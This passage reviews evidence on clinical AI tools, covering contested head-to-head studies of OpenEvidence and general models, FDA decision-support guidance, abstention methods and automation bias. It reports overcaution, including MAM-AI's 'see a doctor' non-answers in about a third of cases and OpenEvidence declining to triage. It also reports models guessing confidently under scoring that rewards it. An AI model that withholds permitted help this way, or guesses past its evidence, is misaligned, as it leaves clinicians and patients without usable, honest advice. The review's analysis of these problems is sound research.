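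The researchers responded by adding the 100 private questions and the physicians' ratings. They also replaced the single grader on HealthBench with a panel of models from three companies. The reviewer was still concerned because the panel consisted of the same three models being compared, and argued that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and revised the paper to say so.

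The reviewer also objected that the researchers had typed questions into the medical products' websites but reached the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software. The researchers replied that the medical products offered no public API. They declined to make the answers the same length or format, because clinicians have to read the answers as each product presents them. That reasoning suits someone choosing between products, but it makes the study less useful for judging source restrictions, because a badly organised answer can score poorly even if the tool searched the right papers.

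The test dates also favoured the general-purpose models. The researchers collected the medical products' answers to the two public benchmarks between September and November 2025, but tested the general-purpose models in February 2026. They tested both groups on the 100 real questions in February 2026, so the gap in dates does not affect the physicians' ratings.

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper and publish an apology. The company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had wanted its API for a competing medical AI, and the paper appeared after the company refused. It also complained that they had not explained how they chose the 100 questions. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests under the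 journal's and institution's policies.

A rival project could have influenced which questions the researchers chose, and outsiders can't check because the full set is not public. It is less likely to have influenced the 12 physicians, who did not know which system they were rating. Wolters Kluwer also said that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for judging answers. Its chief medical officer, Peter Bonis, told Palmer that automated graders tend to favour models that resemble them, an objection that applies only to HealthBench.

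Outside experts Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that the real questions were the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that ratings of a whole answer tend to favour general-purpose models because those models write more fluently.

### A second study with the opposite result

Three days after the paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, Palmer reports. Less than two weeks later, they released a preprint. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that OpenEvidence's users had asked. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each physician saw questions from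 their own specialty and did not know which system had written which answer.

The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost:

$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Ties were common. In direct comparisons of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and they saw no difference in about 40% of cases.

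OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Just over half of these had OpenEvidence accounts, but OpenEvidence also led among those without accounts, though by a smaller margin. TechTarget reported that the company had not disclosed its involvement, but the preprint describes the company's role in its methods and limitations. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

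Answer length explains some of the results. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length does not explain its lead over those two models.

OpenEvidence's widest margin, 38.8 percentage points, was for the quality of its sources. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations, so they could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. Results were similar for physicians who did see citations, but they were asked which answer had more authoritative sources, not whether the sources supported the answer or covered both sides.

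The two studies disagree partly because they used different questions. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to write short questions to GPT, while the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. Each set came from people who had already chosen one kind of tool for their questions.

The choice of questions can't fully explain why the two studies got different results, because both used questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored far below the general-purpose models on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study, but it came first on the 187 HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' preprint, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. Physicians chose between pairs of answers in the preprint, while models checked answers against fixed criteria in the *Nature Medicine* study. The preprint also tested a version of OpenEvidence from June 2026, at least seven months newer than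 the one in the *Nature Medicine* study.

A third group, the ARISE research network, measured harm with the NOHARM benchmark, which draws on real requests for specialist advice. Palmer reports that in the July 2026 results, four medical products (OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health) made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation. The companies could choose whether to give the researchers API access, and UpToDate Expert AI is not in the results.

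NOHARM is good evidence that some medical products are safer on these cases, but none of the three studies can show whether a restricted collection is the reason, because the products also differ in their models, instructions and layout. A direct test would give one model the same questions twice, once with an edited collection and once with an open one, and would include questions on which good studies disagree. Neither head-to-head comparison reported results for such questions separately.

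### What US law encourages

American companies also have a legal reason to shape what their tools do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision support software that meets four criteria:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
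2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

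The fourth criterion gives companies a strong incentive to show references. But a clinician could review every source behind an answer without learning that a guideline outside the tool's permitted collection contradicts that answer.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives FDA's current interpretation, which is not legally binding. FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. Under this guidance, software meets the third criterion if it offers a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not if it gives a specific output or directive. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics of the earlier policy thought it forced developers to add artificial choices where guidelines supported a single best option.

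The 2026 guidance relaxes this rule. If only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other requirements, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, though the software may still legally be a device. In one of the agency's examples, a tool may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. In another, a tool may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

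This leaves companies under some legal pressure not to reduce ambiguous evidence to a single recommendation. Major medical organisations backed each of the two blood pressure targets from 2017, so a company would struggle to argue that only one was appropriate, and listing both would be safer. But the company is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and its choice of sources can influence that judgement. If its collection contains only one of the two guidelines, the question can look settled when it is still contested.

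FDA also recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on, how well it performed in validation studies, and any patient groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should identify relevant "knowns/unknowns". FDA's examples are missing, corrupted or unexpected input data, and do not include conflicting trials. The guidance also says that acceptable medical information should not omit anything material. That could include a large trial with conflicting results, but FDA does not discuss that case.

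The exemption does not require companies to refuse health professionals' questions about individual patients. OpenEvidence accepts such questions, and Feng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their initial sample from questions that included patient information. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device, so companies have a reason to admit only verified clinicians.

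Urgent decisions are a harder case. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that FDA removed time pressure and automation bias from its discussion of the third criterion. Time pressure still counts under the fourth, because a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, a doctor could read the trials comparing tenecteplase and alteplase the evening before, but is unlikely to have time while choosing between them for a patient with an acute stroke. The test depends on what the company intends the software for, but doctors may also use a product sold as a reference work in such emergencies.

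## When a tool declines to answer

A company decides in advance which kinds of questions its tool will refuse as out of scope. Abstention is harder because the tool has to determine whether it can answer a specific question about a specific patient from what it has found.

### What a good refusal contains

In a principled refusal, the tool gives its reason, distinguishes "no good evidence exists" from "I cannot tell", and states what it would need to answer. Clinicians will probably stop searching if they read that no good evidence exists, but have a reason to look elsewhere if the tool says it cannot tell. If a tool fails to find a pregnancy registry and reports that no safety data exist, a doctor may withhold a drug that the registry shows to be safe.

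| Problem | Example | A useful reply | What would allow a firmer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has established the answer | Do lower steroid doses save lives in vasculitis? | They may, but the data are also compatible with more deaths | A larger trial |
| The question lacks a detail | Which antibiotic should I give for a urinary infection? | The choice depends on pregnancy, kidney function and allergies | Those details |
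| The tool lacks the source | What dose of a new anticoagulant is best? | Large trials exist, but the abstract omits the dose | The full report |
| The model is unreliable on this question | Its advice reverses when the same two papers change places | These papers need a human reader | Someone who can appraise them |

When weak evidence is the only problem, as in the vasculitis example, the tool should still answer, because the doctor has to choose a steroid dose whether or not the trials have settled the matter. It can answer by reporting that the evidence is weak, which frees her to decide on other grounds, such as how badly the patient tolerates steroids. In the other three cases, the tool lacks something a person could supply, so it can reasonably withhold a recommendation if it identifies what is missing.

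Researchers often use "abstention" more loosely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. By that definition the vasculitis reply is an abstention, although it tells the doctor what the studies found. The paper separates questions whose answer is unknown, where further details would not help, from questions whose context is underspecified, where further details would help. In its example of an underspecified question, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but leaves out the dog's weight.

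### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this scoring always favours a guess. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a model with even a 5% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. The tenth benchmark gave partial credit for "I don't know", though possibly less than for an answer of fair quality that contained invented facts.

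Their remedy is to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence that the examiner wants. Answering then pays only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0$, which simplifies to $p>t$. With $t=0.8$, a wrong answer costs 4 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points from answering. At 80% it expects exactly 0, the same as for declining, and at 60% it expects to lose a point. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3.)

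The penalty can change which model looks better. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −50 |
| Model B | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 45 |

A developer who relied on the usual score would release Model A, which is wrong ten times as often.

Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the confidence threshold in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to several levels of risk. They also point out that giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty when the search fails to settle a question.

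This argument about incentives does not measure how much of the guessing by today's models comes from benchmarks. The scoring is also poorly suited to contested evidence. A grader that treats "nobody knows" as "I don't know" gives that answer 0, even when it correctly describes the evidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" do not cover every kind of answer.

### Answering only the safer questions

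Selective prediction is the standard way to build abstention into a system. The system gives each answer a score $s_i$ and shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two quantities describe the result. With $a_i=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\qquad\quad \text{selective accuracy}=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

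The symbol $\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]$ is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it declines. Model B above has 60% coverage and 95% selective accuracy (57 out of 60).

A higher threshold reduces coverage, and it improves accuracy only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The model's confidence is the obvious score to use, but it may not meet this condition when the sources are misleading. In the experiment by Han and colleagues with correct and incorrect web pages, models that saw only the incorrect page were 1 to 2 points less accurate when they answered only the 75%, 50% or 25% of questions they were most confident about than when they answered all of them. Answering selectively raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points when the models saw both pages with the incorrect one first.

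Han and colleagues therefore built a conflict-aware score:

$$s=(1-a)\,c-a\,r$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $r$ is the predicted probability that the model is confidently wrong, and $a$ is a weight, which the researchers set at 0.5. A simple classifier predicts $r$ from the model's confidence signals and from embeddings of the question and the pages. They trained the classifier on answers they had already marked, counting an answer as confidently wrong if it was wrong and the model gave it with more than 70% confidence.

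Suppose one answer has a confidence of 0.95 and a predicted risk of 0.60, and another has a confidence of 0.80 and a risk of 0.10. The first scores 0.475 − 0.30 = 0.175 and the second 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. The system would show the second answer above the first, whereas ranking by confidence alone would reverse the order.

The table gives average selective accuracy for the six models on questions held back from training.

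| Pages supplied | Target coverage | Confidence alone | Conflict-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect page only | 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% |
| Incorrect page only | 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% |
| Incorrect page only | 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 75% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 50% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 25% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

The improvement is large, but when given only the incorrect page, the system would decline to answer almost four in five questions and still get more than a quarter of the rest wrong.

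The comparison is uneven because, at the lowest target, the confidence method actually answered about 40% of questions and the conflict-aware method 22% to 25%. Some of the improvement may also not carry over to other questions. The 920 items repeat 81 questions with different pages, and Han and colleagues do not mention keeping all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. If they did not, the classifier could partly have learned which questions each model gets wrong.

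A bigger obstacle is that Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages. Choosing the right classifier in a working tool would require already knowing whether the sources are wrong, which is what the tool is meant to determine. They did not test whether a classifier trained on one arrangement works on another. They also tried training on a substitute label, a sharp fall in confidence compared with the correct page alone. That version had an AUROC of 0.460 with only the incorrect page and 0.581 with both, worse than plain confidence in each case. Training also needs an answer key, which does not exist for questions on which good trials disagree.

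Newer models may need the extra classifier less. Qwen3.5-9B, the only 2026 model in the test, was 81.5% accurate when it answered every question and was given the incorrect page first. Using its own confidence to choose which questions to answer raised accuracy to 95.1% when it answered the smallest share of questions, compared with 97.6% using the conflict-aware score. When it was given only the incorrect page, selecting by confidence alone raised accuracy to no more than 50%.

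### Conformal prediction

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction calculates one from questions with known answers, then returns a set of options that should include the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

First, the system takes a batch of calibration questions and records how far the model was from giving full probability to each correct answer. If $f(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to option $y$ on question $x$, one common score is

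$$s(x,y)=1-f(x)_y$$

It then finds the value $\hat q$ that 90% of the calibration scores do not exceed. For a new question, the set contains every option that scores no higher than that:

$$C(x)=\{y:\,1-f(x)_y\le\hat q\}\qquad\quad P\bigl(y_{\text{true}}\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

For a 90% target, $\alpha$ is 0.1. Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.85, so a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. If the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the set contains one diagnosis and the tool can answer. If it gives them 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, the set contains three. The tool could then decline, or show all three and suggest a test to tell them apart.

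The 90% is an average over questions that resemble the calibration batch, so single-option sets can be wrong more than 10% of the time. The guarantee lapses when clinicians ask about something the batch did not contain, such as a new drug. Like the conflict-aware score, the method needs someone to supply the right answers, so it suits exam questions and confirmed diagnoses better than disputes between trials.

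### Offering a way out

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to study how models respond when information is missing. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, released in January 2026, has about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and the medical education company AMBOSS. Each question appears in four variants: the original, the original with an added option to abstain, a version without its most informative fact, and that same version with the option to abstain. They used GPT-4.1 mini to choose and remove the facts.

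Across the models, adding the option to abstain usually enlarged the prediction sets more than removing a fact did, and doing both enlarged them most. Machcha and colleagues conclude that giving models an explicit option to abstain matters far more than removing information. The table shows results for five of the models on the AMBOSS questions, prompted without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

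| Model (year) | Set size, original | With option to abstain | Fact removed | Both | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 23.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 36.7% | 45.4% |

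For the two GPT models, the missing fact had a larger effect than the added option. Part of the option's effect is mechanical, because one more option allows a larger set. When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, adding the option increased its average set size from 5.71 to 6.71, probably because the set already contained every other option.

A larger set does not mean that the model declined to answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% without the key fact, yet no GPT model in the test abstained on any of the AMBOSS questions. The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked for their best effort. The Qwen models did abstain, but almost as often on complete questions as on incomplete ones, so their abstentions were little help in detecting missing information.

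Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that an expert would decline to answer 38 of them, for instance by ordering more tests. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38, missing 87% of them. They also abstained on 2 of the other 11, where the annotators saw no reason to decline.

Switching on the Qwen models' reasoning mode made them slightly less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found a stronger effect when they tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two models trained further for reasoning, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Allowing more reasoning improved accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse. Models sometimes mentioned the missing information in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

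The scoring argument is one explanation. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with a checkable answer, where only the right answer earns a reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of another model and found that the stage with this kind of reward reduced abstention.

Models did best on questions that nobody can answer, and their results on one dataset of these were nearly perfect. They did much worse when the question left out a detail needed to answer it, and on MediQ, a medical dataset, they almost never abstained when they should have. So a model may decline to answer an open scientific question and still recommend an antibiotic without asking whether the patient is pregnant. A carefully written system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, improved abstention but did not solve the problem. The software that identified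 abstentions agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores should not be treated as those of current models.

### Judging the search before the answer

A tool could also use its search results to decide whether to answer. If no retrieved passage closely resembles the question, the tool's collection may not cover the subject.

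Ren tested this idea on MAM-AI, the offline tool for midwives in Zanzibar. When the search had failed, the planned gate would have skipped the retrieved passages and let the model answer from its training. A tool that declined to answer in those cases would need the same signal. Ren tried several measures based on cosine similarity on 6,228 question-passage pairs that another model had graded for relevance. The best measure separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. The worst, which compared the top passage with the rest, reached 0.57. Ren cites an AUROC of 0.80 as a rule of thumb for a usable cut-off.

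A loose cut-off kept 90% of the passages that fully answered a question, but 74% of all the passages it kept did not fully answer one. A strict cut-off discarded 76% of the useful passages, and most of those it kept were still inadequate. For instance, a study exercise about severe nausea in pregnancy can score as well as a page of treatment advice.

In a smaller test on 300 questions with another model, Gemma 3n, Ren checked whether similarity could predict when the passages would improve the answer. It did no better than chance. Ren concludes that a usable signal would have to come from the model that writes the answer, for example its confidence or the agreement between its repeated answers. But a model can be confident and consistent while following a misleading source.

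### When OpenEvidence declined to triage

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) counted refusals as a separate outcome in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. They asked OpenEvidence to triage patients by how urgently they needed care, using a benchmark that an earlier study had applied to ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. The benchmark contains 30 scenarios written by clinicians, each with and without objective clinical data, and varies the patient's background and the context to make 960 prompts.

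OpenEvidence declined to assign a level of urgency in 65 responses (6.8%), which the researchers call "evidence-seeking refusal". All 65 came from prompts that described only symptoms. These made up half of all prompts, so OpenEvidence declined about 14% of them. A lack of objective data is the right kind of reason to abstain, because including such data reduced the share of non-urgent patients whom OpenEvidence rated too urgent from 78.7% to 57.8%.

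However, OpenEvidence declined to answer and asked for more information only for patients who could stay at home or wait for a routine appointment, where a mistake would have done the least harm. It never declined to triage an emergency, even though missing data mattered most in those cases. When it had only the symptoms, it rated 25% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, compared with none when it had objective data.

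Refusals also complicate the accuracy figure. OpenEvidence gave a recommendation for 449 of the 480 prompts with a clear right answer, and 71.3% of those recommendations were right. Over all 480 prompts, it was right about 67% of the time. Jia and colleagues report that it missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health (12.5% against 51.6%), but they took the ChatGPT Health figure from the earlier study and did not test the two products side by side.

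### Asking, searching longer and answering in part

A tool that lacks a detail can ask for it. Maximin Lange and colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a framework called BODHI (Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive) to make models do this more often. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that one model asked an appropriate clarifying question in less than 8% of cases without BODHI and in 97% with it. For another model, the share rose from zero to about 74%.

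These figures measure how often the models asked questions, not whether the replies improved their advice. Lange cautions that the team has tried BODHI only on written cases. In a clinic, every question takes time, and a tool that always asked would be as uninformative as one that always hedged. A question is useful only if the possible replies would lead to different advice. When there are just two or three possible replies, the tool can skip the question and give advice for each, such as one recommendation for a pregnant patient and another for everyone else.

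When a tool can't find a source, it can search for longer. TechTarget describes an OpenEvidence model called Snow, which searches several times over about five minutes and writes a report. OpenEvidence intends it for complex cases, including those without established evidence. A five-minute search is too slow for a patient with an acute stroke but reasonable for a decision that can wait a few hours. The article gives no accuracy results for Snow.

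A longer search can improve a tool's reply even when nobody has run the relevant trial. A tool that finds nothing in one quick search can justifiably report only that it found nothing, but if it runs several searches across different databases and shows the terms it used, it has better grounds for stating that no good evidence exists.

The tool can also answer the part of a question that the evidence supports. For example, MAM-AI's two sources on emergency contraception give different time limits, but both advise another dose for a woman who vomits an hour after taking combined pills, so the tool can give that advice. For stable angina, it can report that large trials found no reduction in deaths when stents were added, and describe the dispute about chest pain separately.

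A short list of possible diagnoses is another kind of partial answer, but models are poor at producing one. In an April 2026 study reported by Managed Healthcare Executive, Marc Succi of Mass General Brigham and colleagues gave 29 written cases to 21 models. The models were often good at naming the final diagnosis but much weaker at keeping several possibilities open while the evidence still allowed them. A clinician who receives a single diagnosis can't tell which alternatives the model evaluated.

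### The harm of refusing too much

Refusals look safe in most tests because they contain no dangerous recommendations. On 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, Ren's first version of MAM-AI gave advice to see a doctor, or a similar non-answer, 32.7% of the time. Lack of material does not explain this, since the collection had no specific, complete passage for only 10.6% of the questions. The users are nurses and midwives, often in understaffed clinics, and "see a doctor" gives them nothing to do for the patient in front of them.

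Ren rewrote the instructions so that the model addressed a clinician and gave first-line treatment before advising referral:

| | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-answers | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| Share of experts' key facts included | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Dangerous answers | 0 | 1 |

The change removed about 92 non-answers and added about nine potentially harmful answers. Only one answer was rated dangerous. It described standard first aid for a choking child, and a second model classified the rating as a false alarm. A language model did all of this scoring. Its safety scale measures what would happen if someone followed the answer, so it doesn't count harm from a non-answer that delays care.

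The same instructions had a different effect on Gemma 3n, the other model that Ren considered for the device. It had rarely declined to answer before, and its dangerous answers rose from 4 to 11. One of these answers recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Whether a developer should discourage refusals therefore depends on what the model writes instead.

The cost of a refusal can go into the scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$, and declining costs $d$ because care is delayed. Answering is then better when

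$$p-(1-p)L>-d\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L-d}{1+L}$$

With $L=4$ and no penalty for declining ($d=0$), the threshold is 0.8. It falls to 0.6 if $d=1$ and to 0.4 if $d=2$. These values are invented, and in practice both $L$ and $d$ vary from one decision to another. A question about a long-term blood pressure target can usually wait for a colleague's opinion, so $d$ is small. A midwife whose patient is bleeding heavily after birth cannot wait. A tool that declined to name a first treatment because its sources disagreed about the second would leave her worse off than one that named the first and reported the disagreement.

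## What clinicians come to believe about the evidence

Suppose two doctors ask a tool whether a lower steroid dose saves lives in vasculitis. The first reads that it does and prescribes it. The second reads that it could reduce deaths or increase them, but prescribes it too because her patient tolerates steroids badly. A study that scored only their prescriptions would find no difference between them. Their different beliefs about the evidence would matter when a patient asked how sure the doctor was, or when a new trial found more deaths on the lower dose.

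Studies of AI tools often merge three outcomes that this example separates:

| Outcome | Question for the clinician | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which dose would you prescribe? | A dose that suits the patient |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer? | Clinicians are surer when they are right than when they are wrong |
| Knowledge of the evidence | Do the studies settle whether the lower dose saves lives? | "No, it could reduce deaths or increase them" |

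No published experiment appears to have directly measured what clinicians believe about the evidence after reading an AI answer to a contested question. Researchers would need to ask them how strong the evidence is and whether the studies agree. There have been several good experiments on clinicians' decisions and a few on their confidence.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, is the best-studied risk. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o (2024) if they wished. One group received suggestions without errors, while for the other the researchers inserted clinically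 significant errors. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model.

According to the newsletter AI-Rx, some physicians received flawed suggestions on three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. AI-Rx gives the difference as 14 percentage points, which may include a statistical adjustment, since subtraction gives 11.6. If the whole 11.6-point loss came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost an average of about 23 points on those. For the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, the gap between the groups was 18.3 points.

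AI-Rx concludes that the problem is not education, because trained physicians still made these mistakes. The trial can't show that, since it had no untrained group for comparison. It also had errors in half of the cases, more than a good tool would make, so the average loss does not predict what would happen in a clinic. But training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to prevent the physicians' mistakes.

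The researchers could mark the diagnosis in each of these cases as right or wrong. A one-sided answer about a contested treatment may be harder to catch because every sentence in it can be true.

AI can also improve decisions. *Better Together* (2025), an announcement from the Boston teaching hospital BIDMC, describes a randomised trial of how physicians manage patients. Physicians' responses could have caused mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of cases when they had a language model and 5.3% when they had only conventional resources. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had 92 physicians and used GPT-4 (2023). Physicians with the model also spent nearly two minutes longer on each case, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing down. Adam Rodman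 of BIDMC says this possibility needs more study.

### Leaving out good advice

Physicians can also err by ignoring good suggestions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes the NOHARM benchmark, and a later version of the paper adds a randomised study from April 2026. In that study, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's cases. They used conventional resources for two cases, a chat window to GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two, in varying order.

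Software compared each plan with a list of actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm. Precision is the share of the plan's rated actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both give more weight to actions with more serious consequences. The score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

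A plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, so a physician who recommends almost nothing harmful can still score poorly by leaving things out.

Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Those who used AI scored higher still, but this comparison is weaker because they may have been more skilled or had easier cases. Physicians messaged the GPT-5.4 assistant for only 222 of the 404 plans where AI was allowed, and averaged 1.8 messages when they did. Sending more messages was not associated with a higher score.

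Wu and colleagues found in the transcripts that physicians had often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If the physicians had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it.

The transcripts do not show why physicians left these suggestions out. Some may have thought an action too obvious to write down, and the software often counted implied actions as omissions. Many omissions across the benchmark concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not expect to include in a written plan. Still, these results and the trial in Pakistan make it hard to defend general advice to trust AI less. That advice might help physicians reject wrong suggestions, but could also make them discard more good ones.

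Wu and colleagues measured only the plans and did not evaluate citations or ask physicians about the evidence. They could add a question about the evidence fairly easily, because the specialists had rated some actions as uncertain (4 to 6 on a nine-point scale). Asking physicians to identify those actions would show whether they knew where the specialists saw no clear answer.

### How explanations change accuracy and confidence

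In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether written explanations help people judge when to trust an AI's skin diagnoses or simply persuade them. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the relevant areas, a set of similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V (2023). The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

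| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did best overall because the AI was usually right. If the AI's accuracy is $p$ and these effects stay the same, the average change with a written explanation is

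$$13.4p-21.1(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above about 61%. If the AI were right half the time, lay people would lose nearly 4 points. An explanation that helps on ordinary questions could therefore do harm on questions the AI often gets wrong.

The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

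That conclusion is probably too strong, because the physicians' accuracy could not fall much when they started with only one right answer in nine. Their final accuracy was also far below the AI's, which was about 79%. Many did list the AI's diagnosis without ranking it first, since the right answer was among their three choices about 60% of the time. So the physicians resisted the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

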